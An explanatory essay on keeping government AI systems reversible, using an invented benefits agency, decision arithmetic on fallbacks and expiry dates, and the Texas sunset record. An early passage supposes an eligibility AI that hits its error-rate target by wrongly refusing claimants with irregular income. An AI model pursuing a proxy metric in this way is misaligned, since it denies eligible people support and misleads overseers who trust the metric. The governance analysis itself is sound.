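# Keeping AI-shaped institutions reversible: sunset clauses, fallbacks, replaceable parts, appeals and written reasons

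## What reversibility means and which safeguards are proposed

Public bodies increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to screen benefit claims, flag suspect cases and prepare decisions. Reversibility is the practical ability to change or withdraw these systems without unacceptable expense or disruption. A government can have the legal power to end a system and still be unable to manage without it. The main safeguards proposed are expiry and review dates, manual fallbacks, replaceable components with exit plans, rights to contest decisions, and written reasons that people can check.

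A benefits agency might let an AI system decide who is eligible for support. The ministry asks for fewer payment errors, and the error rate falls. Three years later, a caseworker notices that people with irregular earnings keep getting refused. She suspects that the system rejects anyone whose income is hard to verify, because refusing a claim avoids any risk of overpaying it. If she is right, the system has the wrong target, because the agency wanted to pay the right people, not just lower the error rate.

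The agency is invented, but some US states have a similar incentive. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in AI that analyses cases in SNAP, the American food-assistance programme. Under a new federal law, most states with payment error rates of at least 6% will eventually have to cover 5, 10 or 15% of benefit costs themselves, and the national rate was 10.62% in fiscal year 2025. Kevin Thompson, a finance executive quoted in the article, says stricter verification could cut a state's spending by putting benefits out of reach of people who qualify. This does not establish that any of the three states' systems has gone wrong. In South Africa, the High Court held the automated vetting for the Social Relief of Distress grant, which began in 2020, unconstitutional and invalid. The government has appealed, as the legal scholar Mark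 Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

Suppose the head of the invented agency has full legal power to switch the system off tomorrow. Most of the staff who used to assess claims have left, and those who remain have not decided a case by hand in years. The case histories exist only in the system's own format, as scores and codes that nobody can read as a case file. The housing and school-meals offices use the agency's eligibility results every night, so a shutdown would halt their work too. No review is due, and no official has to investigate the caseworker's suspicion or answer her. EU law should narrow that last gap somewhat. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on a model for allocating humanitarian aid, notes that the law classes AI that evaluates eligibility for essential public assistance as high-risk, but that the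 resulting duties apply only from 2 December 2027.

The legal power to stop a system can also be missing. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, analysed 1,213 incidents from a public database of AI harms and found no stop in about 80% of them. Where a stop was possible but absent, usually no one had the legal authority to order it if the harm was informational, economic or societal. For physical harms, and for agentic systems (AI that acts through tools with little supervision), the technical capacity was usually missing. Two language models coded the incidents, and one of Perez's rules put every deepfake incident in the "legal" group, which raises that group's share. Still, the pattern fits the agency's claimants, because the agency can stop its own system but the people it refuses may have no way to make it do so.

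### Lock-in

The agency is drifting towards what researchers call lock-in. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define the term in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), an essay about whether advanced AI could stabilise institutions for millions of years. On their definition, a feature of the long-term future is locked in at a particular time if two things hold:

- Before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run.
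- After that time, the uncertainty is significantly smaller, and far fewer possibilities keep a non-trivial probability.

The definition also applies to a single agency. When the agency signed its first contract, it could have been deciding claims in any of several ways fifteen years later. Once the assessors were gone and the housing office had connected its own software, one of those ways became much more likely than the rest.

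Finnveden and his co-authors deliberately describe lock-in in terms of probability. The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier described it as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues object that this requires specifying who is trying to make the change and what options they have, which is often difficult. The philosopher William MacAskill adds a second reason in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A state of affairs can persist because the people in power could change it but won't, and he counts such cases among the central ones. An institution is therefore locked in when some feature of it is likely to persist, either because changing it would be too difficult or expensive or because those in charge don't want to. These causes need different safeguards, since retraining assessors won't make a minister who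 likes the savings order a review, and a review won't bring back assessors who are gone.

An arrangement can persist for good reasons. Finnveden and his co-authors concede that their definition does not distinguish a rash decision to fix today's best guess from a thoughtful society that has reflected at length and is unlikely to change its mind. Similarly, an agency that has checked its system, found it sound and kept it will probably still have it next year. Reversibility depends on whether the agency could have changed or dropped the system if the check had found problems.

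Lock-in can also build up. MacAskill describes a government that secures its hold on power for ten years, uses those ten to secure twenty more, and then uses the twenty to secure forty. At the agency, each contract term leaves fewer people who remember the old procedure, which makes the next renewal easier to grant. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative paper set around 2049, uses the term "reversibility threshold" for the point in such a process after which institutions cannot rebuild lost human expertise by normal means, because the investment needed would be too large to seem rational. The paper leaves the location of the threshold as an open research question, so the concept cannot yet be used to tell how close an agency is to it.

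None of this has to show on an organisation chart. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) argues that formal sign-off can stay with officials while practical judgement moves to the software that filters the records and drafts the decisions. At the agency, a manager still signs every batch of refusals, but she bases her approval on a summary that the system produced.

### Authority to correct, and somewhere to go

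*Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of 72 works on national control over AI, splits the ability to change course into two conditions. The first, which Tran calls authoritative corrigibility, is an institution's capacity to connect a challenge backed by evidence to a decision that can change practice. This requires a way to record the evidence, access to a responsible authority, a reasoned response that others can review, and practical powers to carry the response out. An advisory panel whose findings never reach the people who control the contract does not meet this condition. An agency that examines a complaint and decides to keep its system can still meet it, provided the agency documents its reasons and safeguards and leaves the decision open to revision.

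The other condition is retained option value, the practical scope for changing course after an institution has committed its resources. The institution might be able to modify the system, move to another provider, return to a simpler process, or end the application while the underlying service continues. Tran uses the term qualitatively, although economists can quantify the value of a right to exit.

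Two imaginary hospitals show that an institution can meet some of the conditions without meeting the others. At one, an oversight committee can order the suspension of an AI system, but the hospital has no safe way to treat patients without it. At the other, switching systems would be technically easy, but no responsible body has to consider a well-founded challenge. The benefits agency, as described, has both problems. Its head has the power to act but no workable alternative, and the caseworker has no way to get their evidence to the head.

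### The five safeguards

Under a sunset clause, a law, agency or authorisation ends on a set date unless someone actively renews it. This changes the reversion point, which is what applies if decision-makers agree on nothing. Under ordinary law the reversion point is the current rule, and under a sunset clause it is whatever applied before. If the agency's permission to use the system ran for four years, supporters would have to secure a decision to keep the system, whereas today critics have to secure one to end it. MacAskill has separately proposed making large commitments temporary for related reasons. A review clause is weaker, because it requires an evaluation by a set date but nothing ends automatically if the evaluation doesn't happen. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), whose text dates from 2018, recommends what it calls a sunset clause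 for public-sector AI that takes decisions about people. It suggests evaluating the system after, say, three years and considering abolishing it if the results disappoint, which is a review clause because nothing ends automatically. Such terms can also go into contracts. *The urban right to AI* (2026) proposes re-commissioning, update and sunset clauses for AI in public spaces, and would apply them to tools that a city builds itself as well as to those it buys.

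A manual fallback consists of the staff, skills, records and procedures an agency needs to deliver a service without the AI system. Shelby (2026), writing about financial firms in *The AI Resilience Gap*, argues that a fallback that is "documented but not resourced is not a control". The firm must staff it, keep people competent to work without the AI, and exercise it often enough to keep it viable. Shelby's cases are stylised illustrations, so the argument rests on reasoning about how organisations work, not on measured results. Few rules require such a fallback. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, along with American continuity rules for health care, electricity and banking, and found none that requires the capacity to deliver a service without AI. British financial regulation, which does not cover benefits agencies, addresses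 the matter indirectly by requiring firms to keep disruption to important services within set limits, whatever the cause. Shelby argues that this requirement already covers firms' AI.

Replaceable components make it easier to leave a supplier or system. In a modular design, engineers can swap one part without rebuilding the rest because the parts connect through stable, documented interfaces. An exit plan is a prepared and funded way to leave a supplier or system while the service continues. Tran lists what leaving a cloud provider may involve for an essential service: rewriting applications for a different interface, transferring large datasets, replacing identity and monitoring services, rebuilding customised models and retraining staff. Shelby sorts AI dependencies by how a firm could cope with losing them. The firm can replace a "substitutable" dependency with another model or provider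 in acceptable time. If it loses a "degradable" one, it can fall back on a reduced or manual service. If it loses an "irreducible" one, the service stops. The agency's contract may describe the eligibility system as degradable because caseworkers can step in, but once the caseworkers are gone, the system is irreducible. Keeping alternatives available costs money every year, because it requires duplicate skills and migration tests that look wasteful until they are needed.

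Contestability is the ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have someone with authority change it. A refused claimant knows things about her own earnings that the agency's data may not show, so appeals can bring in evidence from outside the system. Perez observes that a person who contests a loan or a grade wants that decision revisited, not the model halted, and regards this as the right design for individual cases. But it means an agency can correct its decision for every claimant who appeals and go on refusing the ones who don't. *Policy myopia* also warns of "legitimacy laundering", in which a formal channel for objections gives an institution the standing to delegate even more to machines. This is plausible, but the paper offers it only as a scenario. A test would check whether agencies that open appeal routes then hand over more decisions than they otherwise would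 have.

Written reasons help people notice errors. A rationale is a written statement of why a rule or decision takes the form it does, in terms a person can check. A claimant refused with only the words "Score below threshold" has nothing to check. If the stated reason is "Average income from March to May exceeded the limit", she can compare it with her payslips, and the caseworker can ask why the rule averages over three months when seasonal workers earn most of their money in spring. Without such reasons, a faulty system can appear to work. Shelby describes a credit model that answers every request on time while its applicants gradually change, so that the service is "continuously available and continuously wrong". Ordinary monitoring detects outages but misses this kind of error.

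The safeguards depend on one another. Contest rights and written reasons mainly serve Tran's first condition, because they bring evidence to someone who can act on it. Fallbacks and replaceable parts serve the second. An expiry date forces a decision at a known time, but it doesn't provide the evidence for that decision or an alternative to renewal. New claims will keep arriving after the agency's authorisation expires, so a legislature that knows nobody can process them by hand will probably renew it.

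### What an expiry date ends

An expiry date can apply to the authority to use an AI system or to a rule that restrains AI, such as a statute requiring a human to check every refusal. The two expiry clauses may be worded identically, but they have opposite effects if the legislature does nothing. Letting the authority lapse ends the use of the system, along with any flaws it may have, while letting the restraining rule lapse leaves the system running and removes a protection for claimants.

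Perez discusses an example of each. Some researchers propose building controls into AI chips so that the chips stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator periodically renews their authorisation. Inaction would therefore turn the AI off. Perez's own proposal is for emergency orders halting dangerous AI activity, each of which would expire after a short period unless the authority showed again that it was necessary. This default is reasonable because a power to shut systems down could be misused and an order can outlast the emergency behind it. But a general argument for expiry dates cannot settle both cases, because letting an emergency order expire removes the legal bar to restarting the AI, whereas letting a chip's authorisation expire shuts it down.

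A single statute may both authorise the agency's system and require a yearly audit of it. When the statute expires, the audit ends. The system also ends if the agency has no other legal basis for automated decisions, but it can continue if the agency's general administrative powers allow it. A reader therefore needs to know what law remains after the expiry date, as well as the date itself, to tell what will end.

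### On paper, in use, and in effect

Evidence about a safeguard can show that it exists on paper, that people use it, or that its use changes something. Tran similarly distinguishes formal arrangements, documented operation, and outcomes traced from a piece of evidence to a decision and its implementation. A statute can establish that the agency's claimants have a right of appeal, and appeal statistics can show how many use it. Only the agency's own decision records can show whether a run of successful appeals led anyone to change the eligibility system. Tran likewise treats a contractual right to terminate, or a list of other vendors, as weaker evidence that an institution can leave a vendor than a tested migration or a funded continuity plan.

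Tran compared the United States, China and France and found much fuller accounts of resources and formal coordination than of challenges followed through to a correction. Tran selected the sources purposefully, and they leaned towards English. Tran treats the missing records as leaving open whether such corrections happen.

Answering the second question requires counting the cases in which a safeguard was needed, because its use rate is the share of those cases in which people actually use it. A fallback that nobody has used may exist only on paper, or there may have been no failure that called for it. Use of appeals is even harder to measure, because the claimants who most need one include people who never learn that their refusal was a mistake, and no count includes them.

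Tran points out that a cancelled deployment or a new supplier does not by itself show that an institution learned anything, since a price shock or a budget cut may explain the change. If the benefits agency drops its system in a year when its funding falls, this shows that the agency could stop using it, but not that the caseworker's evidence played any part in the decision.

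## What theory predicts about expiry dates and exit rights

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) explains why leaving a choice open can be valuable. Its example is a wilderness that can be developed at any time but never restored. No one yet knows how much people will value the wilderness, but they will know more later. A planner who preserves the land can still build if she learns that few people care about it, but if she builds first and then learns that they care a great deal, she cannot restore it. Preservation therefore has an extra value, which she misses if she compares only the costs and benefits she expects today. This holds even for a planner who does not mind risk.

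This extra value is called quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment, and credits the idea to Arrow and Fisher and to Claude Henry, who also published in 1974. It exists only if there is something to learn, so the benefits agency gains nothing by waiting if it would know no more about its AI system in two years than it does today.

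The result is firmest for all-or-nothing choices. An agency can also commit by degrees, for example by letting the system handle a tenth of claims at first. For some choices of this kind, economists have found that the prospect of learning is no reason to hold back. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

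### What an exit is worth to the agency

A worked example shows how much an exit can matter. Suppose an agency's AI system saves 10 million a year for ten years, but with probability 0.3 a flaw appears after year 2, such as the wrongful refusal of people with irregular earnings. From then on the system loses 40 million a year, counting the harm to claimants, back payments and court cases. Keeping a manual fallback ready costs 2 million a year while the AI runs, and leaving the system costs 10 million once. After leaving, the agency has no further savings or losses. Gains and losses count equally in every year.

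If the agency adopts the system with no way out, it gains 100 when the system has no flaw. When the system has a flaw, the agency gains 20 over two good years and then loses 320 over eight bad ones, for a total of −300. If the agency keeps a fallback and always switches to it when there is a flaw, it gains 80 when the system has no flaw. When the system has a flaw, the agency gains 8 in each of the first two years and loses 10 by leaving, for a total of 6.

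| Choice | No flaw (probability 0.7) | Flaw (probability 0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not adopt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adopt with no exit | 100 | −300 | −20 |
| Adopt with a fallback, always used | 80 | 6 | 57.8 |
| Adopt with a fallback, never used | 80 | −320 | −40 |

So the agency should turn down a system that it cannot leave, even though the system will probably work perfectly. If exit is guaranteed, the same system is well worth having. The worst choice is to pay for a fallback and never use it, because the agency then bears the full loss from the flaw as well as the cost of the fallback.

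Real fallbacks fall somewhere between the last two rows. Let q be the use rate, which here is the probability that the agency actually leaves once a flaw has appeared. The expected value is then

0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × [6q − 320(1 − q)] = −40 + 97.8q.

Adopting the system with a fallback is better than adopting it with no exit only if q is above about 0.20, and better than not adopting it at all only if q is above about 0.41. Between those two values, the fallback makes adoption better, but the agency would still do better not to adopt the system.

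Neither this arithmetic nor any other model in this section can determine q. To leave a flawed system, someone has to notice the flaw, the evidence has to reach a person with authority, that person has to decide to act, and the fallback has to work. If each step has a 0.8 chance of success, independently of the others, all four succeed with probability 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, which is almost exactly the break-even point. An agency can therefore be fairly good at every step and still gain next to nothing by adopting. The use rate will also differ between flaws. Staff notice within hours when payments stop, but wrongful refusals of people who don't appeal can go on for years, so a good record with the first kind of failure is weak evidence of how an agency will handle the second.

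The value of adoption also depends on how quickly the agency leaves a flawed system. The agency loses 42 in each year it keeps one (40 from the flaw and 2 from the idle fallback), which lowers the expected value of adoption by 12.6. Suppose nobody acts until the authorisation expires, and the agency then always leaves if there is a flaw. Adoption is worth 32.6 if the authorisation expires at the end of year 4, but −5.2 if it expires at the end of year 7. In the second case the agency would have done better to refuse the system, even though its safeguard worked.

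The agency might also wait. Suppose another agency has just started using the same system, and any flaw will show there within two years. Waiting, and then adopting for the remaining eight years only if the system proves sound, is worth 0.7 × 80, or 56. An agency that ignored the chance to learn would value waiting at zero. Waiting is nearly as good here as adopting at once with a perfect exit, and it needs no fallback. But it depends on another agency going first, and if every agency waits, none will learn whether the system is sound.

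### Decisions that stay correctable

David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, made the "dilemma of control" famous in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, change has become slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his example of the car. In 1908 changing how people built and used cars would have been simple, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol.

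Collingridge thought better forecasting would not solve this. He advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that mistakes do little damage and are quick and cheap to find and fix. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, draw out some of the practical advice. When nobody knows what a correction would cost, options with low fixed costs are preferable because a wrong choice loses less money. Many small units leave more room for change than a few large ones. Collingridge treated long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on special infrastructure as warning signs, and looked for them in nuclear power, high-rise housing, irrigation schemes and the space shuttle. A single national eligibility system that also feeds the housing and school-meals offices would show several of these signs.

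He also described a "hedging circle" in energy planning. Planners expect demand to grow and build extra capacity to be safe, consumers use more because supply is plentiful, and the growth in demand then seems to prove the planners right. Something similar could happen to the agency's staff. If managers expect the AI to take over most claims, they stop hiring assessors. A few years later there are too few assessors to handle the claims, which looks like proof that the agency needed the AI.

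Croy objects that correctability costs money, and that nobody can tell how much of it to buy without the predictions that Collingridge said were impossible, because the inevitable mistakes might be rare or trivial. The agency's figures support him. If the probability of a flaw is 0.1 instead of 0.3, adopting with no exit is worth 60, and the fallback improves on that only if q is above about 0.61. If the probability is below about 0.06, the fallback loses money even if the agency uses it every time. So someone who knows nothing about the probability of a flaw can't say whether to pay for a fallback.

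But Croy himself says that total ignorance is unusual. He thinks people can make partly reliable predictions about most technologies, and he recommends that at least some of the options under development be correctable. A benefits agency has decades of experience with payment errors and failed computer projects, so it can conclude that a serious flaw is more likely than 6% without knowing the precise probability. *Social Control of Technological Risks* identifies cases that may be harder, including risks that depend heavily on how people respond to an innovation, and technologies whose capabilities are diffuse and poorly defined. General-purpose AI in a government office plausibly fits both descriptions.

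Leaving can also become harder with time, which the worked example ignores. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, presents a formal model in which temporary pressure to save money or reduce delays leads a government to expand its use of AI in administration. When the pressure passes, a later government inherits the installed systems and the routines that staff have built around them. It undoes some of the expansion but stops once further changes no longer seem worth the trouble, so it never reaches the arrangement it would have chosen from scratch. This is a theoretical result, and Peterson does not measure how often it happens.

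The agency's figures suggest one way it could. Suppose connections to other offices have raised the cost of leaving from 10 to 50. Leaving a flawed system after year 2 would still save a net 286 over the next eight years. But a minister who looks only at next year's budget would keep the system, because leaving would cost 50 and staying would lose only 42 that year.

### What happens if nobody agrees

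An expiry date is one way to make such a minister decide. Its effect depends largely on the reversion point, the outcome that applies if a proposal is rejected. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, built the standard model of this. An agenda setter, such as a school superintendent who wants the largest possible budget, makes a proposal that voters can only accept or reject. They showed that the worse the reversion point is for voters, the larger the budget the setter can get them to approve. In one of their examples, a highway department wants to replace a bridge, and voters will approve a more expensive replacement if the old bridge is in worse condition.

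To apply the model to the agency, we can place each policy on a line according to the percentage of claims that the AI system may decide without a caseworker. The current law allows 60%, up from 0% before that law. The ministry, which drafts the bills, would like 55%. The median legislator, whose vote decides whether a bill passes, would like 20% and always prefers the option closer to that.

- Without an expiry date, rejecting a bill leaves the law at 60, which is 40 points from what the median legislator wants. She will accept anything nearer, so the ministry proposes its own favourite, 55, and gets it.
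- With an expiry date, rejecting the bill takes the figure back to 0, which is only 20 points from what she wants. She will accept nothing above 40, so the ministry proposes 40. (When she is exactly indifferent, assume she votes yes.)

The expiry date has brought the law down from 60 to 40, 15 points lower than it would otherwise have been, without ending it. Someone who counted only terminations would record a renewal and conclude that the clause had done nothing. Low termination counts, such as those from sunset reviews in Texas, therefore don't prove that expiry dates have no effect. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose 2015), a Mercatus Center study, likewise treats sunset review mainly as a bargaining method that gives state legislatures more influence over what agencies do. A review can end in abolition, continuation with changes, or no change.

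In the same model, expiry can look like a bad idea. Suppose the current law already stands at 20, where the median legislator wants it. Without an expiry date, she rejects every change and the law stays at 20. With one, rejection would take the figure to 0, so the ministry can again propose 40 and she will accept it. On these numbers, expiry helps her only if the existing law is above 40. If the law is anywhere between 0 and 40, expiry gives the ministry a threat it didn't have before. Romer and Rosenthal warned of this in 1978, when Congress was considering bills that would have made federal programmes expire unless it renewed them. They argued that such a rule might strengthen the agency running a programme if a majority could not accept the programme's budget falling to zero.

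School budgets in Oregon offer some evidence that the threat is real. Before 1987, a school district whose voters rejected its proposed levy often had to fall back on very low spending or none. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" let districts keep at least the previous year's spending in cash terms. *The twilight of the setter*, by Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, finds that the safety net sharply limited districts' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with a low one. These were local votes on school spending, so they are better evidence for the general mechanism than for any particular prediction about AI laws.

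The bargaining over the benefits agency depends on whether caseworkers can still take over from the AI. The model assumed that returning to 0 meant caseworkers deciding every claim, which the median legislator thought somewhat too cautious. If the caseworkers have gone, returning to 0 means that nobody decides claims. Suppose she considers that as bad as letting the AI decide 70% of them. She will then accept anything up to 70%, so the ministry gets the 55% it wants and the expiry date makes no difference. A legislature that wants a sunset clause to give it some bargaining power therefore has to pay for the fallback until the clause takes effect.

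Even a good reversion point may not be enough. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022) model an agenda setter who can make a series of proposals, adapting each to the policy left in place by the previous vote. In their model, the setter always gets her favourite outcome, whatever the initial default. The result applies to "rich" policy spaces, including the division of benefits. A renewal bill that covers automation, appeals, audits and regional funding looks more like one of these than a choice along a single line. The result also assumes that one person controls the agenda throughout, so an expiry date will be more useful in a legislature where critics of the system can propose their own bills.

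### The price of renewal

The need for renewal also gives power to anyone who can block it. A committee chair who refuses to schedule a vote leaves a permanent law in place but causes an expiring one to lapse. She could hold up the renewal of the agency's system until the supplier agrees to open an office in her district, although the office has nothing to do with whether claimants get correct decisions. A central question in *Temporary Legislation*, by the legal scholar Jacob Gersen (2007), is how expiring laws affect organised interests' ability to lobby for favours and legislators' ability to extract favours from those interests.

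Suppose a law brings a company a benefit of v each year, and let δ be the present value of 1 received a year from now. A permanent law that is never repealed is worth v/(1 − δ) to the company, or 10v if δ is 0.9. A four-year law with no chance of renewal is worth v + δv + δ²v + δ³v, or about 3.4v. The company should therefore pay much less for the temporary law. But legislators can ask for another payment when it expires, and Gersen notes that a series of short deals may bring them more in total than one long deal.

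Gersen is otherwise fairly favourable to temporary laws, especially as a response to newly recognised risks. Making and defending laws takes so much effort that it matters a great deal whether a law lapses or continues by default. A temporary law is usually easier to pass and harder to continue. Deciding in stages lets legislators use information that arrives later and gives an initial panic time to fade. Gersen finds that neither temporary nor permanent laws always have the lower total cost. He points out that opponents of a short law have little reason to spend effort on early repeal, since they can wait and block the renewal. This could be expensive for the agency, because a flaw that appears in year 2 costs 42 a year while its critics wait for year 4.

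Kysar (2011) argues in *Lasting Legislation* that sunset provisions tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. She also disputes the argument that temporary laws restrain public spending because Congress considers their cost again at each renewal, whereas the official estimate for a permanent law covers only a limited number of years. She replies that shifting baselines and exceptions to the budget rules undo much of this restraint, and that lawmakers can consider the full cost of a permanent law anyway. Fagan, in *Law and the Limits of Government*, is more hopeful about information, since temporary laws can lead lobbies to reveal more of what they know. He also finds that legislatures use temporary laws to push the political burden of changing the tax code onto their successors.

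These views are compatible if the quality of the information depends on who has it. A supplier seeking renewal has a strong incentive to tell the legislature how much money its system has saved, but nobody has the same incentive to count the people the system wrongly refused. An expiry date will give the legislature useful evidence only if someone independent of the supplier has been collecting it since the system began.

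### The case for temporary commitments

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill argues for expiry because of a more distant worry. He thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, could let people make commitments that bind indefinitely, because AI systems could keep enforcing them. He proposes that any major new law or institution include a reauthorisation clause, which works like a sunset clause, after, for example, twenty years. He finds the idea most compelling where people do not yet have the wisdom to know the right answer, as with the rights of AI systems, the ownership of resources in space, and perhaps the governance of a national or international project to build AGI. This is one of many ideas that he says he has not examined in depth, and he expects some of them to prove mistaken.

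MacAskill suggests that a law could expire after a certain amount of computation instead of a set number of years. If AI greatly speeds up events, twenty years might contain far more change than the drafters expected, and a limit based on computation would arrive sooner. Similarly, a benefits agency could make its authorisation expire after two million decisions, or whenever the supplier replaces the underlying model.

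MacAskill quotes a letter in which Thomas Jefferson told James Madison that every constitution and every law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years", because the earth belongs to the living. Gersen describes the more practical reasons other American founders gave. Alexander Hamilton defended the constitutional two-year limit on army funding, arguing that it would make legislators reconsider the army regularly and vote in public, and would give the opposition a chance to raise the alarm. When the first Congress debated whether a revenue law should expire, Elbridge Gerry anticipated later models of reversion points by arguing that without an end date, the president or a single house could block the law's repeal.

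MacAskill's example of success is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its members began with "interim agreements". After five years they started to negotiate "definitive agreements", which came into force four years later. MacAskill says that making the first agreements temporary helped to bring in countries other than the United States. This is good evidence that a promise to reopen the terms can make people willing to sign. It is weaker evidence for automatic expiry, because the members started a negotiation after five years, which looks more like honouring a review clause.

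### What a commitment is worth

When a government keeps its options open, it can create uncertainty for everyone else. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, observes that firms usually cannot recover what they invest but can often postpone investing, so they have the same reason to wait as Arrow and Fisher's planner. Stable and credible policy therefore matters if a government wants them to invest. Suppose the agency's supplier could spend 30 on software that gives claimants clear reasons for each decision, and would earn 5 a year from it. Over ten years it would make a profit of 20, but if the authorisation lapses after four years, it loses 10. The supplier will go ahead only if it thinks the chance of renewal is better than one in three. An expiry date that lawmakers added to protect claimants could discourage an improvement that would have helped them.

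Claimants also benefit from stability. A seasonal worker can plan around an income-averaging rule if she expects it to last, and a right to have a person review the refusal of her claim is less useful to her if it might expire every four years. It therefore makes sense to give an unproven system a short term and a basic protection a long one, even when both are in the same statute.

Fin Moorhouse raises a different kind of objection in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). Some deals that benefit everyone are possible only while nobody knows how things will turn out. Insurance is the familiar case, since no insurer will cover a house that lightning has already struck. Moorhouse applies this to a contest between the United States and China in which advanced AI lets one side take nearly everything. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning, the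 winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1, and both sides care about proportional changes, so that going from 10 to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 1,000. The gamble is then worth only as much to each side as a guaranteed 100 units, whereas an agreement to split the resources would give each side 5,000.

The deal becomes harder to reach as the likely winner becomes clearer. A side with a 95% chance of winning would value the gamble at about 6,300 units and refuse an equal split. On Moorhouse's figures, both sides will accept an equal split only while each side's chance of winning is between roughly 8% and 92%. A general policy of delaying binding commitments until people know more would rule out such agreements. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the related point that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people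 work on them beforehand.

Moorhouse sees some value in time limits because they make it safer to sign a deal whose consequences nobody fully understands. He thinks the provision for a review after 30 years may have made the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 possible. But if one side has become stronger by the time a deal expires, the new terms will reflect its strength, and much of the original benefit will be lost. Knowing this, both sides may race to improve their positions before the deal expires, which could break it early. He also worries that people will sign away too much before they understand what it is worth, and suggests limits on how much anyone can commit and ways to cancel deals that were clearly unwise from the start. He is quite uncertain whether great powers could enforce such an agreement at all.

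The point about insurance applies to ordinary agencies as well. Two regional benefits agencies could agree to lend each other trained assessors if either one's AI system fails. Both have reason to sign while neither knows whose system is flawed, but once one system has failed, the other agency has little to gain from signing. If each system has a 30% chance of a flaw and the flaws are independent, both agencies will need the assessors in only 9% of cases, so they can share a smaller and cheaper reserve. If they bought the same system from the same supplier, any flaw will probably affect both agencies and the pact will be of little use. The pact should outlast the period in which a flaw might come to light, so the agencies could reasonably authorise their AI systems for four years at a time and sign the pact for ten.

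## What happened when agencies and rules reached their expiry dates

Since 1977, many Texas state agencies have had expiry dates. An agency ends on its date unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it, usually for another 12 years. The Texas record broadly fits the bargaining model, which predicts that legislators will often use such dates to get changes instead of closing agencies. The record also shows that much of an institution can remain after it is abolished.

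### How a Texas review works

A Sunset Advisory Commission of five senators, five state representatives and two members of the public runs the reviews. According to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025), 134 bodies are due for review over the next 12 years, an average of 22 in each two-year cycle. If the invented benefits agency were in Texas and due to expire in 2027, its review would go like this:

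1. By September 2025, the agency sends the commission a report on its own performance.
2. The commission's staff examine the agency, take confidential comments from the public, and publish a report with recommendations.
3. The commission holds a public hearing on the staff report. At a later meeting, it votes on what to recommend.
4. Between January and June 2027, the legislature considers a renewal bill containing the recommendations. Legislators can remove them or add their own, and the governor can veto the bill.
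5. If no bill passes, the agency's abolition takes effect. It can keep its full powers for up to a year while it winds up its business.

Reviewers must now also assess how each agency uses AI and how this affects its work. The caseworker who suspects that the system rejects people with irregular earnings could tell the commission's staff in confidence, and the staff would have the right to inspect the agency's files. A refused claimant would get less help, because the commission does not take up individual cases and cannot override an agency's decisions. The usual interval between reviews is also long. The AI system in the worked example lasted only ten years, so a flaw that appeared in year 2 could do all its damage before the next review. Legislators can choose an earlier date, since 12 years is the maximum.

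When Texas abolishes an agency, its contracts remain valid, and the governor must name another agency to carry them out. But the abolished agency's own rules expire at the end of the winding-up year unless the law provides otherwise. So if the benefits agency were abolished, its contract with the AI supplier could continue after a rule requiring caseworkers to check refusals had expired.

### The Texas record

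Texas has conducted 603 sunset reviews since 1977, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews*. The state has abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright, and abolished another 54 but moved or merged their functions. If each of these came from a separate review, about 7% of reviews ended in outright abolition and 9% in a transfer or merger. The legislature has enacted 80% of the commission's recommendations since 2001.

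The commission produced these figures itself and presents them as proof of success. The 80% is hard to interpret because ten of the commission's 12 members are legislators, who can presumably guess what their colleagues will accept. The commission also claims savings and revenue gains of $1.1 billion since 1985, but some of this is forecast. It expects the changes from 2025 to save a net $135 million over five years, which depends on an estimated $147 million from placing prisoners in rehabilitation programmes faster. Jonathan Waller, whose 2009 dissertation Baugus and Bose summarise, found that states with sunset laws spent slightly less than other states, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

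The most recently abolished agency is the Texas Lottery Commission, which ran the state lottery and regulated charity bingo. Legislators had accused it of ignoring illegal online ticket sales and a money-laundering scheme. In 2023 one group had bought 99% of the 26 million possible combinations in a draw and won $95 million. In 2025 the legislature passed neither of two bills to renew the commission, and it ceased to exist on 1 September.

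The lottery continued under the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation. The Texas Tribune's *Spared from dissolution, Texas Lottery gets a second chance under new management* (2025) reports that most of the lottery commission's nearly 300 employees kept the same jobs in the same offices. The Texas Secretary of State's *Texas Lottery Commission Rule Transfer* shows that all of the commission's rules moved to the department too. Legislators said they kept the games mainly because the revenue goes to public schools, which had received about $1.4 billion that fiscal year by the end of July.

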